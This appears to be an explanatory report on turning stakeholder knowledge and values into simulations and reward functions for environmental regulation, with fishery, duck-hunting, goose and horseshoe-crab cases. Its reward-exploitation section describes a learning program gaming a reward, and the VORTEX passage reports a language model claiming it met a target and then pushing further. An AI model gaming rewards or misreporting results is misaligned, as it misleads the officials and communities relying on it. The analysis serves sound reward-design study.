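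In 2001, Olivier Barreteau, François Bousquet and Jean-Marie Attonaty described an early case from irrigated farming in the Senegal River valley. They had already built an agent-based simulation of the irrigation schemes, and they turned a simplified version into a game so that the farmers could see and challenge the simulation's assumptions.

In the fishery, each player would run a boat, with a loan to repay and a share of the quota. The organisers might see that players head for the spawning grounds whenever the quota is nearly used up, or that they tell their relatives where the fish are. Modellers would add these habits to the model's crews and run it over fifty simulated years, longer than any game could cover. They would then show the players the result and start the cycle again.

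Of the three methods, companion modelling comes closest to producing a simulated environment that a learning program can use directly, because the finished model already computes the result of each action. It also takes the most time, and a dozen players may not fish the way the whole fleet does. Players who know the game will influence a real quota have a reason to play more responsibly than they fish, so modellers should check the simulated crews against landing records.

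### Pooling many people's maps

Any one person's map will contain errors, but a regulator might hope that the errors cancel out when many people's maps are combined. *A long road to shared understanding* recounts that in 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair, and their average was off by only a pound.

Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, collected causal maps from people involved in pike fishing in Germany, averaged them and compared the result with scientific knowledge. The map pooled from a diverse crowd was comparable to the best scientific understanding.

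However, Aminpour and colleagues found that pooling more maps could make the average worse. When they averaged the maps within each type of stakeholder first, and then across the types, larger samples did better.

Suppose, for example, that the true strength of the link from seals to the fish stock is −0.3. Crews put it at −0.7 on average, processors at −0.2 and birdwatchers at −0.1. Three people from each group give an average of −0.33, which is close. A bigger survey reaches 80 crew members, five processors and five birdwatchers, and its average is −0.64 because most of the answers now share the crews' error. Averaging within each group first, and then across the groups, brings the estimate back to −0.33.

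The correction works only if the groups err in different directions. If everyone in the harbour believes the same myth about seals, averaging will not remove it. The result also depends on who defines the groups, because each group counts equally regardless of size. Splitting the crews into trawlers and netters would raise their share of the average from a third to a half. People with the same occupation may also think differently. *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* offers a way to check this by measuring how far apart people's maps are within and between groups.

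Later studies support the case for diversity. In *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems* (2021), Aminpour and other colleagues studied striped bass in Massachusetts, where commercial fishers, recreational fishers and managers each know different parts of the system. A map pooled from all three groups matched expert knowledge more closely than maps pooled from only one group.

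*Stakeholder diversity matters* examined a catch-and-release bonefish fishery with little or no formal monitoring and too few data for a standard stock assessment. Pooling knowledge from diverse groups again gave better information about the stock's condition and trend. This fishery is closer to those where regulators most need local knowledge, since a well-studied fishery can rely on its scientists. The study did not test Indigenous knowledge and leaves open whether the same principles apply to it.

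This supports pooling as a way to draft a model, but it doesn't justify treating the pooled map as settled, particularly where scientific knowledge is too limited to check it.

### Drafting maps with language models

Preparing maps from interviews with hundreds of people takes a long time if someone has to extract every link by hand. Language models could do this work, but the most direct test with a measured error rate, *From text to map* (2024), is already old. Niyousha Hosseinichimeh and colleagues used a language model to draw causal diagrams from written text, and the model found about 60% of the links that human modellers had identified.

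*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) tested seven language models on a related skill, turning transcripts of people thinking aloud into graphs of their reasoning. Human coders needed 8.25 hours for 50 transcripts. At that rate, the full set of 4,947 would take them 816 hours. All seven models agreed with the human coders significantly less than the human coders agreed with one another. The best models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which are well behind those available at the end of 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed.

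In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), language models assigned passages from humanitarian interviews to categories in a codebook. The best models matched two experts' agreed codes in 87% to 93% of cases. This task is easier than mapping causes, where the program must also find each link, its direction and its sign.

Even at 90% accuracy, a map with 40 links would contain four errors on average, and if the errors were independent, fewer than 2% of such maps would be entirely right. One wrong sign can turn a loop that steadies the stock into one that makes it collapse. Repeating the task doesn't necessarily help, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The humanitarian study ran each transcript through the models seven times and kept the most common answer, but the best language models gave the same code in every run.

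The most worrying errors are plausible ones. A language model trained on a lot of text about fisheries may add a textbook link that the speaker never mentioned, or drop a local observation because it is unusual, even though the interviews are meant to collect such observations. Each link in a draft map should come with the words from the interview that support it, and the person interviewed should be able to correct the map before anyone combines it with others. Staff could also map a random sample of interviews themselves, without seeing the drafts, to estimate the model's error rate on their own material.

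### When groups disagree about how nature works

When people disagree about whether something happens at all, it is better to keep a model of each view than to average them. Adaptive management does this, using Bayes' rule to update each model's probability as monitoring data come in. Suppose the processors, who depend on spring deliveries, don't believe that trawling on the spawning grounds does any harm. Averaging their view with the opposing one would assume half the damage, which neither side believes.

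Each model starts with a weight of 0.5. The regulator closes the grounds for one spring and then surveys the stock. The probability of a result like the survey's, called the likelihood, was 0.2 under the crews' model and 0.05 under the processors' model. Multiplying each likelihood by its model's starting weight gives 0.1 and 0.025. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.125, gives new weights of 0.8 for the crews' model and 0.2 for the processors'. A second year with the same likelihoods would raise the weight of the crews' model to about 0.94.

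The weights on the two models changed only because the regulator closed the grounds. Both models fit the past equally well and set r at 0.3 while trawling continues, so they would have predicted the same stock if the grounds had stayed open. Before paying for monitoring, a regulator should therefore ask which action would make the rival models give different predictions, and whether anyone is willing to try it.

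Weights can also mislead, because they always add up to one. Likelihoods of 0.0002 and 0.00005 would give the same 0.8 and 0.2, even though both models would have predicted badly. The regulator should publish how far off each prediction was, as well as the weights.

The tool then searches for the policy with the best weighted average performance across the models. A reinforcement learning program can do this by training in both simulated environments and spending more time in the more likely one. However, Chapman and colleagues observe that as adaptive management models gain ecological and social detail, limits on computing often force analysts to consider fewer models.

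### Rival models in American duck hunting

American regulators have used this approach for duck hunting since 1995, in response to a long argument about whether hunting reduces duck numbers. Some biologists thought hunting deaths were additive, meaning they added to natural deaths. Others thought they were compensatory, meaning fewer ducks would die of other causes if hunters shot some. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service notes that this kind of uncertainty makes decisions more contentious.

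Biologists also disagreed about how sharply breeding success falls as the population grows. The competing answers to the two questions were combined into four models of the mid-continent mallard, the duck whose numbers determine the general season across the middle of the country. Each year the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service compared the models' predictions with the spring survey and gave more weight to those that had predicted better. By 2006, according to the Service, the models in which breeding success falls only weakly had 91% of the weight. In those models, a population thinned by hunting recovers more slowly, which favours caution. After eleven years of data, it was still unclear whether hunting deaths were additive.

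Learning has been slow partly because the regulations have hardly varied. The programme's harvest data from 1998 to 2023 all come from liberal seasons, in which hunters shoot about 11% of adult male mid-continent mallards. The Service expects 9.4% under a moderate season and 5.5% under a restrictive one, but these forecasts rest on earlier beliefs about how the seasons differ, because it has no experience of either under the current rules. The Service describes its learning as passive. It would learn more by trying a restrictive season in a good year, but hunters would have less opportunity to hunt.

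When the Service did change a rule, monitoring pointed to a smaller effect than it had forecast. In 2002 it allowed moderate and liberal seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later. Its analysts expected this to raise the share of mallards shot by two percentage points. The estimate from data up to 2023 was 0.4 points, although the Service warns that this figure is unreliable without a controlled experiment.

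The objective has stayed broadly the same, but the Service has adjusted the conditions around it. In 2003 it agreed to a request from the four Flyway Councils, which bring together state wildlife agencies along the main migration routes, to rule out closed seasons whenever the count reached 5.5 million mallards. In 2008 it moved Alaska's mallards into a separate western stock, so it had to lower the threshold. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but simulations suggested that hunters in the Mississippi and Central flyways would then face closed seasons 70% more often. The Service settled on 4.75 million, which kept the policy's expected performance the same.

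Other revisions changed what the models represent. Since 2019, the general season on the Atlantic coast has depended on four kinds of duck instead of mallards, because those four represent the region's birds better. The Service also now chooses each season before that year's spring survey, so its policy has to account for the previous year's season.

The biggest change came in 2022, when a single model replaced the competing mallard models. It includes a number for how far hunting deaths add to natural ones, which analysts re-estimate every year, so the old argument is now about degree. The estimates in the Service's 2024 report imply that a liberal season lowers the yearly survival of adult males from about 76% to 69%. If hunting deaths were fully additive, survival would fall to about 66%, so the answer for these birds seems to lie between the two original positions, though nearer the additive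 one. A single model with adjustable numbers can represent such an answer more easily than four fixed models can. However, it can't reveal an effect that its equations leave out, while using several competing models at least encourages people to add another.

The programme has been more open to competing hypotheses than to participation by competing groups. A working group of federal, state and Canadian agencies, formed in 1992, proposed it. The Flyway Councils have one member from each state. Their meetings are public, but hunters and birdwatchers have no vote of their own. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, the states are close to partnership and everyone else is at consultation.

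The model also has unusual authority. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reports that neither it nor the Councils have recommended departing from the prescribed general duck season since 1995. Under its 2026 rule, the Service will adopt the prescribed limits unless there are urgent biological reasons to tighten them or missing data require a temporary adjustment. Looser limits would require a new rulemaking. Anyone who dislikes a season therefore has to challenge the model or the list of possible seasons. The Service will publish changes to the models for comment, and it will consider changing the list every five years, with at least a year's notice.

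The latest surveys have brought the policy closer to changing. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) supplies the data for the 2027–28 season. HuntingLife, a hunting blog that draws on figures from the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, reports 5.9 million mallards, down 11% in a year and the lowest since 1993, and 4.8 million ponds. According to the blog, the new adaptive harvest report still points to liberal seasons in all four flyways.

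If the last season was liberal and there are 4.75 million ponds, the published policy for 2025 prescribes another liberal season at 5.5 million mallards, a moderate one at 5.25 million, a restrictive one at 4.75 million and a closed one at 4 million. The headline count can only be compared roughly with these figures, because it covers a slightly different area from the one the policy uses and analysts update the policy every year. But another decline like the last one could bring the first moderate season in decades, and the first real test of what such a season does.

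Many hunters would object that hunting isn't the problem. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* describes a panel where scientists and biologists argued that water on the prairies affects duck numbers far more than current harvests do, and blamed the decline on drought and the loss of wetlands. The mallard model can account for drought because its state includes ponds, but its only actions are hunting seasons. It can shorten the season in a dry year but cannot compare that with restoring wetlands, even if restoration would produce more ducks.

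## Turning stated values into a reward function

A tool can compare shorter hunting seasons with restored wetlands only if someone has decided what counts as a better result. People usually state their values as worries and demands, but the tool needs one number for each outcome. Structured decision making is a common way to turn those worries and demands into numbers. *Using Decision Science for Monitoring Threatened Western Snowy Plovers to Inform Recovery* applies a typical version to a shorebird in five steps: frame the decision, state the objectives, list possible actions, predict what each action would do for each objective, and weigh the trade-offs. In a learned decision tool, the simulated environment predicts the effects of each action, and the reward function encodes the objectives and trade-offs.

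### Ends, indicators and curves

When asked what they value, most people start by naming means rather than ends. In the imaginary fishery, a crew member wants a higher quota and a birdwatcher wants a ban on spring trawling. A facilitator keeps asking each of them why until they name something they want for its own sake. The crew member may turn out to want a steady income, and the birdwatcher may want enough fish in the sea for terns to feed their chicks. Only these ends belong in the reward function, because a tool rewarded for the ban itself would recommend it even where it did nothing for the terns.

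The north-west and south-west European population of greylag geese, for example, grew from about 30,000 in the 1960s to around a million, and governments, farmers, hunters and conservationists disagreed about how many there should be. *Setting population-size targets for geese causing socio-economic conflicts* (Johnson, Heldbjerg and colleagues, 2021) describes how an international working group approached the problem. The group first listed what geese do, such as damaging crops, striking aircraft, fouling parks and pleasing birdwatchers, rather than starting from the number of geese. Twenty-one goose specialists then judged how each effect changes with the number of geese by dividing 100 points among a few ready-drawn curves. The organisers told them to leave out their own values because governments and interest groups would supply values separately.

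*Prototyping structured decision making for water resource management* (Peterson, McCreless and colleagues, 2024) describes a short version of the process tried in the San Francisco Bay-Delta. The stakeholder group proposed 14 management actions and used existing models to look for areas of agreement. Peterson and colleagues concluded that a full process might work.

Each objective needs an indicator that the simulated environment can calculate. For the fishery, tonnes landed could stand for income, and tonnes of fish left in the sea could stand for the terns' food supply. A utility function then turns each indicator into a score. Schuwirth, Honti and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis for integrated water quality assessment and management support*, scored Swiss streams from 0, for the worst pollution expected in a Swiss river, to 1, for unpolluted water, and placed the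 legal limit at 0.6. They based their curves on law and science rather than stakeholders' wishes, because the harm a pesticide does to a stream doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The curve for a fishing crew's catch would have to come from the crew, because only they can say what the catch is worth to them.

Midvalue splitting is one way to ask crews how much they value different catches. The analyst names the worst and best catches, say zero and 20,000 tonnes, and asks which catch lies halfway between them in value. If the crews answer 5,000, the first 5,000 tonnes matter as much to them as the next 15,000. A square-root curve fits that answer. On that curve, two years at 10,000 tonnes score 100 each, or 200 in total, while a closed year followed by 20,000 tonnes scores about 141. A reward that counted only tonnes would score the two histories the same. The curve can therefore account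 for a crew's need for steady income, for example to pay a mortgage.

*Using Bayesian Population Viability Analysis to Define Relevant Conservation Objectives* lists other methods. An analyst can ask people at what point a result becomes unacceptable, how much of one thing they would give up for more of another, or what guaranteed result they would accept instead of a higher but uncertain one. The last question measures attitudes to risk, which may differ from attitudes to good and bad years, so both are worth asking about.

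In an experiment with 320 people, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* found that the analyst's starting point in midvalue splitting could shift people's answers. For example, an analyst who opens with "would it be about 10,000?" may hear 8,000 from a crew that would otherwise have said 5,000. A simple precaution is to start half the panel with a high number and half with a low one, then report the difference between their answers.

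### Weights from swings

Swing weighting asks people to compare specific changes, because a general question about how important fish stocks are compared with catches doesn't say how much of each is at stake. Each person imagines that every outcome is at its worst level and picks the one they would most like to move to its best. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person scores the other swings against it. The analyst then divides each score by the sum of the scores, so that the weights add up to one.

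Seven governments and seven organisations, including hunting, farming and conservation bodies, set the weights for the geese. They gave the highest weights to habitat damage, crop damage and bird strikes. Some participants told the organisers that it was hard to represent everyone they were supposed to speak for. Johnson and colleagues accept that a second round would probably produce different weights.

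The way the list divides objectives also affects their weights. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, worked with local residents in a lake and river regulation case to study splitting bias, in which an objective may gain weight when the analyst presents it in more detail. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, examined equalizing bias, a tendency to give different objectives the same weight. These biases give whoever writes the list influence over the weights. If people spread their points evenly, an objective that appears as two lines gets nearly twice the weight. The goose analysts merged three kinds of government cost into one line before asking for weights. That makes sense for a single bill, but it may have lowered the weight that costs received.

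Online forms also distort people's answers. When people set budgets with sliders in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017), the most common answer for every item was the slider's starting position. When they assigned weights to the items, they rarely went below the default of 5 and instead raised the weights of other items.

Swing weighting also requires people to imagine unrealistic situations. In the fishery, one swing leads to a catch of 10,000 tonnes a year from an empty sea. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, criticises the method for this. The paper instead uses comparisons that start from a less extreme reference point, and it lets the expert answer with ranges, which give a range of weights. Accepting ranges seems better than forcing someone who is unsure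 to name a single figure.

### The fishery with a value on fish left in the sea

The fishery shows what a weight does once it is in the reward. Suppose each tonne left in the sea earns w every year, where a tonne caught earns 1. At a steady stock of B tonnes, the catch equals the growth, so the yearly reward is:

rB(1 − B/K) + wB

One more tonne in the sea changes the steady catch by r(1 − 2B/K) and earns w. The reward is highest where these add up to zero:

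r(1 − 2B/K) + w = 0, so B = (K/2)(1 + w/r)

When w is zero, this equals 50,000 tonnes, the same as in the catch-only fishery. The table uses r = 0.4 and K = 100,000 tonnes, as before.

| w | Best steady stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Catch lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 10,000 | – |
| 0.1 | 62,500 | 9,375 | 625 |
| 0.2 | 75,000 | 7,500 | 1,875 |
| 0.3 | 87,500 | 4,375 | 3,125 |
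| 0.4 | 100,000 | 0 | 4,375 |

Each row adds 12,500 tonnes of fish to the sea, but the first addition reduces the fleet's catch by about 6% and the last reduces it to zero. Two sides who argue about whether living fish should count at all may be disagreeing over the part of the range where adding fish to the sea reduces the catch least.

Even a small weight on the stock can have a large effect, because it applies to the whole stock every year. At a weight of 0.1, a stock of 62,500 tonnes earns 6,250, which is 40% of the total reward. At 0.4 the fishery closes, even though a fish in the sea still counts for less than half as much as one landed. A panel should therefore see the stock and catch that each weight produces before it agrees to any of them.

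Swing weights can mislead in a similar way. If catch runs from zero to 10,000 tonnes and stock from zero to 100,000, equal weights mean that 100,000 tonnes in the sea are worth as much as 10,000 tonnes caught, so w is 0.1. If the analyst then decides that no one would let the stock fall below 50,000 tonnes and makes that the worst case, equal weights give w = 0.2, and the recommended catch falls from 9,375 to 7,500 tonnes only because the range changed. A consistent birdwatcher would halve the points for the smaller swing to keep w at 0.1. Many people wouldn't notice the change, so the analyst has to ask for the weights again whenever a range changes.

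The result depends on biology as well as values. If r is 0.2 rather than 0.4, a weight of 0.1 leaves 75,000 tonnes of fish in the sea and a catch of only 3,750 tonnes, and a weight of 0.2 closes the fishery. When managers revise r after monitoring, the same stated values can produce a very different quota. The panel may then want to reconsider its weight, and nobody should treat that as inconsistency.

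### Sums, products, limits and guarantees

Adding up weighted scores is only one way to combine them. Let the catch score be the catch divided by 10,000 and the stock score be the stock divided by 100,000. The choice of rule then leads to these steady results:

| Rule | Stock (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores with equal weights | 62,500 | 9,375 | Whoever can improve their score at least cost to the other |
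| Multiply the scores | 66,667 | 8,889 | Whoever is at risk of getting almost nothing |
| Make the lower score as high as possible | 75,000 | 7,500 | Whoever is worse off |
| Keep at least 60,000 tonnes in the sea, then maximise catch | 60,000 | 9,600 | The fleet, once the limit is met |
| Guarantee a catch of 8,000 tonnes, then maximise stock | 72,361 | 8,000 | Birdwatchers, once the guarantee is met |

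In a weighted sum, a good result on one objective can make up for any failure on another. Schuwirth and colleagues give the example of a stream that scores a perfect 1 for pesticides and 0 for nutrients. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5. Taking the lower score, a rule often called "one out, all out", gives 0. They found both unsatisfactory, because severe pollution can be offset in the sum, and the minimum rises only when the worst problem is cleaned up. As compromises, they suggest averaging the two results, which gives 0.25, or using a modified product, which gives 0.23.

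A plain product is zero if either score is zero, so it strongly protects each side from losing everything. The units don't matter, so scoring the stock out of 200 instead of 100 leaves the best stock unchanged. But the result does depend on where zero is set. If the stock score starts at 50,000 tonnes instead of at an empty sea, the best stock rises from 66,667 to about 78,900 tonnes, and the catch falls to about 6,670 tonnes. Birdwatchers would therefore have good reason to argue for that baseline.

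Hard limits suit requirements that the law forbids trading off against other goals. European law requires a minimum goose population, which the working group set at 35,000 and 73,000 breeding pairs for the two groups of birds it manages. The preferred targets, 70,000 and 100,000 pairs, were above both limits and scored 0.7514. The runner-up, with 80,000 pairs in the second group, scored 0.7513, so the method narrowed the choice but barely separated the top two options. In June 2020, the working group adopted targets based on the analysis.

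In a changing environment, no policy can guarantee that a stock will never fall below a limit. A workable limit therefore includes a probability, such as "below 60,000 tonnes in no more than one year in twenty", and a rule for what happens if drought or disease causes a breach anyway. Without that rule, the tool may have no permitted action in the year when the regulator most needs advice.

### Discounting and the time horizon

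The discount factor, γ, looks like a technical setting, but it can cancel a weight that people have argued over for months. Once each tonne left in the sea also earns w the next year, the earlier formula for the best stock under discounting becomes:

B = (K/2)(1 + (w − (1/γ − 1))/r)

In this formula, discounting acts as a negative weight on living fish. At γ = 0.95, the term 1/γ − 1 is about 0.053, so it cancels a weight of 0.053 that a panel places on fish in the sea. The best stock is then 50,000 tonnes, the same as with no weight and no discounting. With w = 0.1, discounting lowers the best stock from 62,500 tonnes to about 55,900. If a panel chooses the weights and an analyst chooses the discount factor, the analyst may have more influence on the result.

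The time horizon also affects which policy the tool chooses. If the tool maximises total catch over ten years and the reward gives no value to the fish left at the end, the best policy from a starting stock of 50,000 tonnes is to take 10,000 tonnes a year for nine years and 60,000 in the tenth, leaving no fish. Giving the final stock a value prevents this, as does running the simulation far beyond the years that matter. Choosing that value again requires a judgement about people who are not taking part in the design, many of whom are not yet born.

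### Combining people who disagree

So far the reward has used one w, but a panel's members will choose several. Suppose five members choose 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Using the mean, 0.14, leads to a stock of 67,500 tonnes and a catch of 8,775 tonnes. Using the median, 0.1, leads to a stock of 62,500 tonnes and a catch of 9,375 tonnes.

The mean reflects how strongly people feel, which also makes it easy to manipulate. If the last member claims 1.0 instead of 0.4, the mean rises to 0.26 and the catch falls to 5,775 tonnes. Members who have already answered zero can't offset this unless the form accepts negative values. The median stays at 0.1 whatever the last member claims, but it depends heavily on who has seats. Two more crew members who answer zero would lower it to zero.

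The goose working group used a third method, the consensus-convergence model, which gives more influence to participants whose weights resemble other people's. Like-minded members therefore strengthen each other, while a small group with an unusual and serious grievance counts for less. Two of the seven organisations were hunting bodies, so Johnson and colleagues go too far when they say the method is immune to powerful special interests. The method made little difference here, because the results were close to simple averages.

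Voting works well when the options lie along one line. In the fishery, each panel member prefers stocks closer to their own ideal, so the median member's choice of 62,500 tonnes would beat any other stock level in a majority vote. With more varied options, majorities can go round in circles. Suppose the crews, the processors and the birdwatchers have one vote each:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
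|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | Large, variable quota | Spring closure | Small, fixed quota |
| Processors | Small, fixed quota | Large, variable quota | Spring closure |
| Birdwatchers | Spring closure | Small, fixed quota | Large, variable quota |

The variable quota beats the closure by two votes to one, the closure beats the fixed quota, and the fixed quota beats the variable quota, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

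In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule removes this kind of difficulty entirely. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. The rule must work for any set of rankings, put A above B if everyone does, and order A and B based only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator.

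The theorem doesn't show that fair group decisions are impossible, or that cycles are common. A group can still choose the median when options lie along one line. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use how much people care, such as averaging points, provided that one person's 100 points can be compared with another's. Regulators who average weights are making that substantial assumption, even if they don't say so. In a related result from the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that under almost any voting rule with three or more possible winners, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their ranking.

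In bargaining theory, the settlement depends on what each side would get if talks failed. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. If failure would leave both sides with nothing, the fishery gets the 66,667 tonnes in the "multiply" row above. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same share of its largest possible gain, which here means 75,000 tonnes. But if last year's quota of 10,000 tonnes carries over when talks fail, the crews can only lose by agreeing, and both formulas leave the quota unchanged. If a court would close the fishery instead, the birdwatchers have nothing to gain from a deal.

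### When the tool exploits the reward

Even an agreed reward can produce bad results, because a learning program will exploit any gap between the formula and what people meant. Suppose the fishery's reward counts living fish at the survey on 1 April, and the tool may choose the dates of the season. It can score well by keeping the season closed until the survey and then allowing heavy fishing. The April count would be high, but there would be too few fish left for the terns in May.

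A reward for controlling chronic wasting disease, a fatal disease of deer, shows how such gaps can arise. *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions* (2026) defines the yearly reward as a weighted sum of three changes: the rise in the healthy share of the herd, the fall in the infected share, and the fall in environmental contamination relative to herd size. The reward is meant to help the population recover while reducing disease, but no term measures the number of deer on its own. A herd of 100 with 90 healthy animals has the same healthy share as a herd of 10,000 with 9,000. The contamination term offers some protection, since a shrinking herd raises the ratio of contamination to herd size unless contamination falls just as fast.

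When the reward is based on yearly changes, its undiscounted total over twenty years also depends only on the difference between the start and the end. A policy that let the disease spread for most of that time and cleared it at the end would score as well as one that cleared it early. Whether a trained policy would do either of these things depends on the rest of the model, but a hunter who watched a few simulated decades would soon notice if the deer had disappeared.

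The main reason to run trials with participants is to check whether the reward function ranks outcomes as they do. The analyst trains a policy, then shows participants several simulated futures as histories of catches, stocks and closed seasons, without the reward scores. Participants rank the histories, and the analyst compares their ranking with the reward function's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score. When there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Five histories make ten pairs, so eight agreements and two disagreements give 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal.

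One example is a car that gets 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that crashes one time in ten and otherwise arrives averages 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked. Few people would agree with that ranking, though each of the three numbers looks sensible alone.

The researchers tested the measure on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choosing rewards for a small test problem. With it, their rate of choosing rewards that led to good policies rose by 41%, and 82% preferred having it. This is encouraging for technicians but is weak evidence that a harbour panel can rank simulated futures reliably. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that repeatedly adjusting a reward after watching one policy can fit it too closely to one algorithm or setting. Keeping some histories back for a final check, including droughts and crashes, helps because a policy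 that performs well in ordinary years may not in bad ones.

### Software that helps to write the reward

Several recent methods automate part of this work. Most tests of these methods have used invented preferences, and most of the others have involved people with no stake in a real decision.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) learn a separate reward for each group by training a model to predict how satisfied that group would be with each action and outcome. Another model predicts the outcomes. The software then tries several compromise rules, including Nash's and one that raises the lowest score, and picks the rule that does best on a weighted set of measures. In tests on real data about loans and infant health, the compromise rules scored better on fairness but worse on accuracy than systems built only to predict. No banks, borrowers or parents took part, so the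 researchers wrote each group's rewards themselves and added random noise. They also assume that people answer honestly. The approach makes each group's influence easier to trace, but someone still has to weight the measures that select the rule, and an official could keep adjusting those weights until the preferred compromise won.

Other methods start from plain language. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps an existing reward and uses a language model to add small bonuses in response to requests. Its main test simulated a health programme that could help up to 400 of 800 mothers at a time. The original policy gave 22% of its help to mothers on low incomes. After a request to favour them, that rose to 75%, but the programme's total benefit fell. The paper's sample request is to "slightly prefer" a group, but most officials would consider this increase more than slight.

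Xiong and Tambe present it as an advantage that nobody has to state a weight, but their proof assumes that the language model's bonuses correspond to some weight, so the software still chooses one. A published log shows the practical risk. When asked to favour older mothers, the program raised their share of help from 47.6% to 53.3% and reported that it had met its target of 50%, but then recommended a larger bonus to reach 50%. The next round lost a little more benefit for no stated purpose. *Balancing Act* (2024) partly addresses this by having the language model only propose rewards, while a separate component chooses among them by an explicit rule.

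A reward function written by a language model can also fail to match what people want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that asking a language model to write the reward directly often failed, even with a very detailed description of the goal. Their method instead uses language models to propose a short list of measurable features, then learns the weights from choices between pairs of imagined outcomes. On an insulin task that put health risks first, the resulting reward scored 0.85 on the ranking measure described above, compared with 0.27 for a reward written directly from the same realistic description. On one traffic task, the directly written reward did better.

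The choices in that study came from formulas or a language model. When formulas supplied them, the method used 1,000 error-free choices or 2,000 noisy ones, so a panel of eleven would each have to make at least 90. Many of the imagined outcomes are also physically impossible, and the researchers leave open whether people can judge them sensibly, which has been a problem for swing weighting for decades.

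Public agencies have come closer to this kind of tool in health than in environmental regulation. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked with the country's health ministry and public health institute on choosing which rural health posts to upgrade. A language model turns written expert advice into a number of upgrades for each district, and an algorithm chooses the sites while guaranteeing a share of the best possible population coverage. That share is 1 − e^(−αβ), where α and β, each between 0 and 1, limit how far advice can override coverage. The guarantee is at most 63%, and only about 12% at the settings in the paper's worked example (0.25 and 0.5), although actual coverage can be much higher. The study used real data and government partners, but it relied on a language model to judge how well each plan followed the advice, which the experts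 could have judged better.

Tests with human participants have so far used tasks fairly different from a regulator's. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, recruited 30 people at a Canadian university. A language model discussed examples with each person, suggested possible reasons for their judgements, and asked them to reconsider. The resulting personal reward functions were 9–12% more accurate than those made without the discussion. The topics were respectful behaviour in an apple-picking game and dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the language model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Still, the result supports giving people time to think before recording their values. Keeping a separate reward function for each person also leaves open how to compromise between them, whereas a single pooled one would hide that choice.

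*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) involved many more people. Its budget exercise, which 814 Americans completed, compared three ways of taking part: speaking in a discussion themselves, being represented by an AI agent that had interviewed them, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Quotas made the sample resemble the population in age, gender, race and politics. Like a randomly selected panel, such a sample would contain few people who fish for a living.

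*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal for regulation itself. One AI agent would represent each stakeholder group, and a published rule would combine the groups' preferences into a recommendation. An official who rejected the recommendation might have to explain why in public. People would enter their preferences through a website or app, and the system would flag old regulations for review when facts or values changed. Nobody has built such a system for regulators.

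The paper's example is a plan to put every polluting power plant in one neighbourhood. A simple majority would approve it, because most people live elsewhere. If votes were weighted by the harm each person would suffer, the neighbourhood might be able to block it. Publishing the voting rule would be an improvement on letting an official decide in private. But weighting votes this way requires a measure of harm, and the result could depend on whether that measure includes asthma, noise or falling house prices. The power companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over the definition, and the money to start long before most residents had used the app.

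## A full case: the horseshoe crab harvest model of Delaware Bay

Each year, regulators consult a model on how many horseshoe crabs the bait fishery may take in Delaware Bay, on the US east coast. Fishers and conservationists have argued for more than fifteen years over what the model should reward, and in 2026 fourteen people from both sides helped to revise it. Fishers catch the crabs as bait for conch and eels. Red knots flying from South America to the Arctic stop in the bay every May and fatten up on the eggs that the crabs lay on its beaches. Medical companies draw the crabs' blood and release them. The blood clots when it meets bacterial toxins, so it can be used to test drugs for contamination.

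### The conflict and the first model

Bait harvests rose steeply in the 1990s, and red knot numbers fell soon afterwards. Compass Resource Management's *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework Stakeholder Engagement Final Report* (2026) lists published estimates ranging from 152,900 birds in 1989 to 17,108 in 2004, though researchers used different methods. Conservationists blamed the loss of female crabs. New Jersey banned the bait harvest in 2008, and in 2014 the federal government listed the rufa red knot, the subspecies that visits the bay, as threatened.

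The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which 15 states manage shared fisheries, wanted a way to set quotas that both sides could accept. In 2009 scientists, managers and stakeholders agreed on the goal of harvesting as many crabs as possible while leaving enough for migrating shorebirds. To turn the goal into numbers, they tied the value of catching females to two thresholds, 11.2 million female crabs and 81,900 red knots. The red knot figure reflects a later adjustment to how scientists count the birds.

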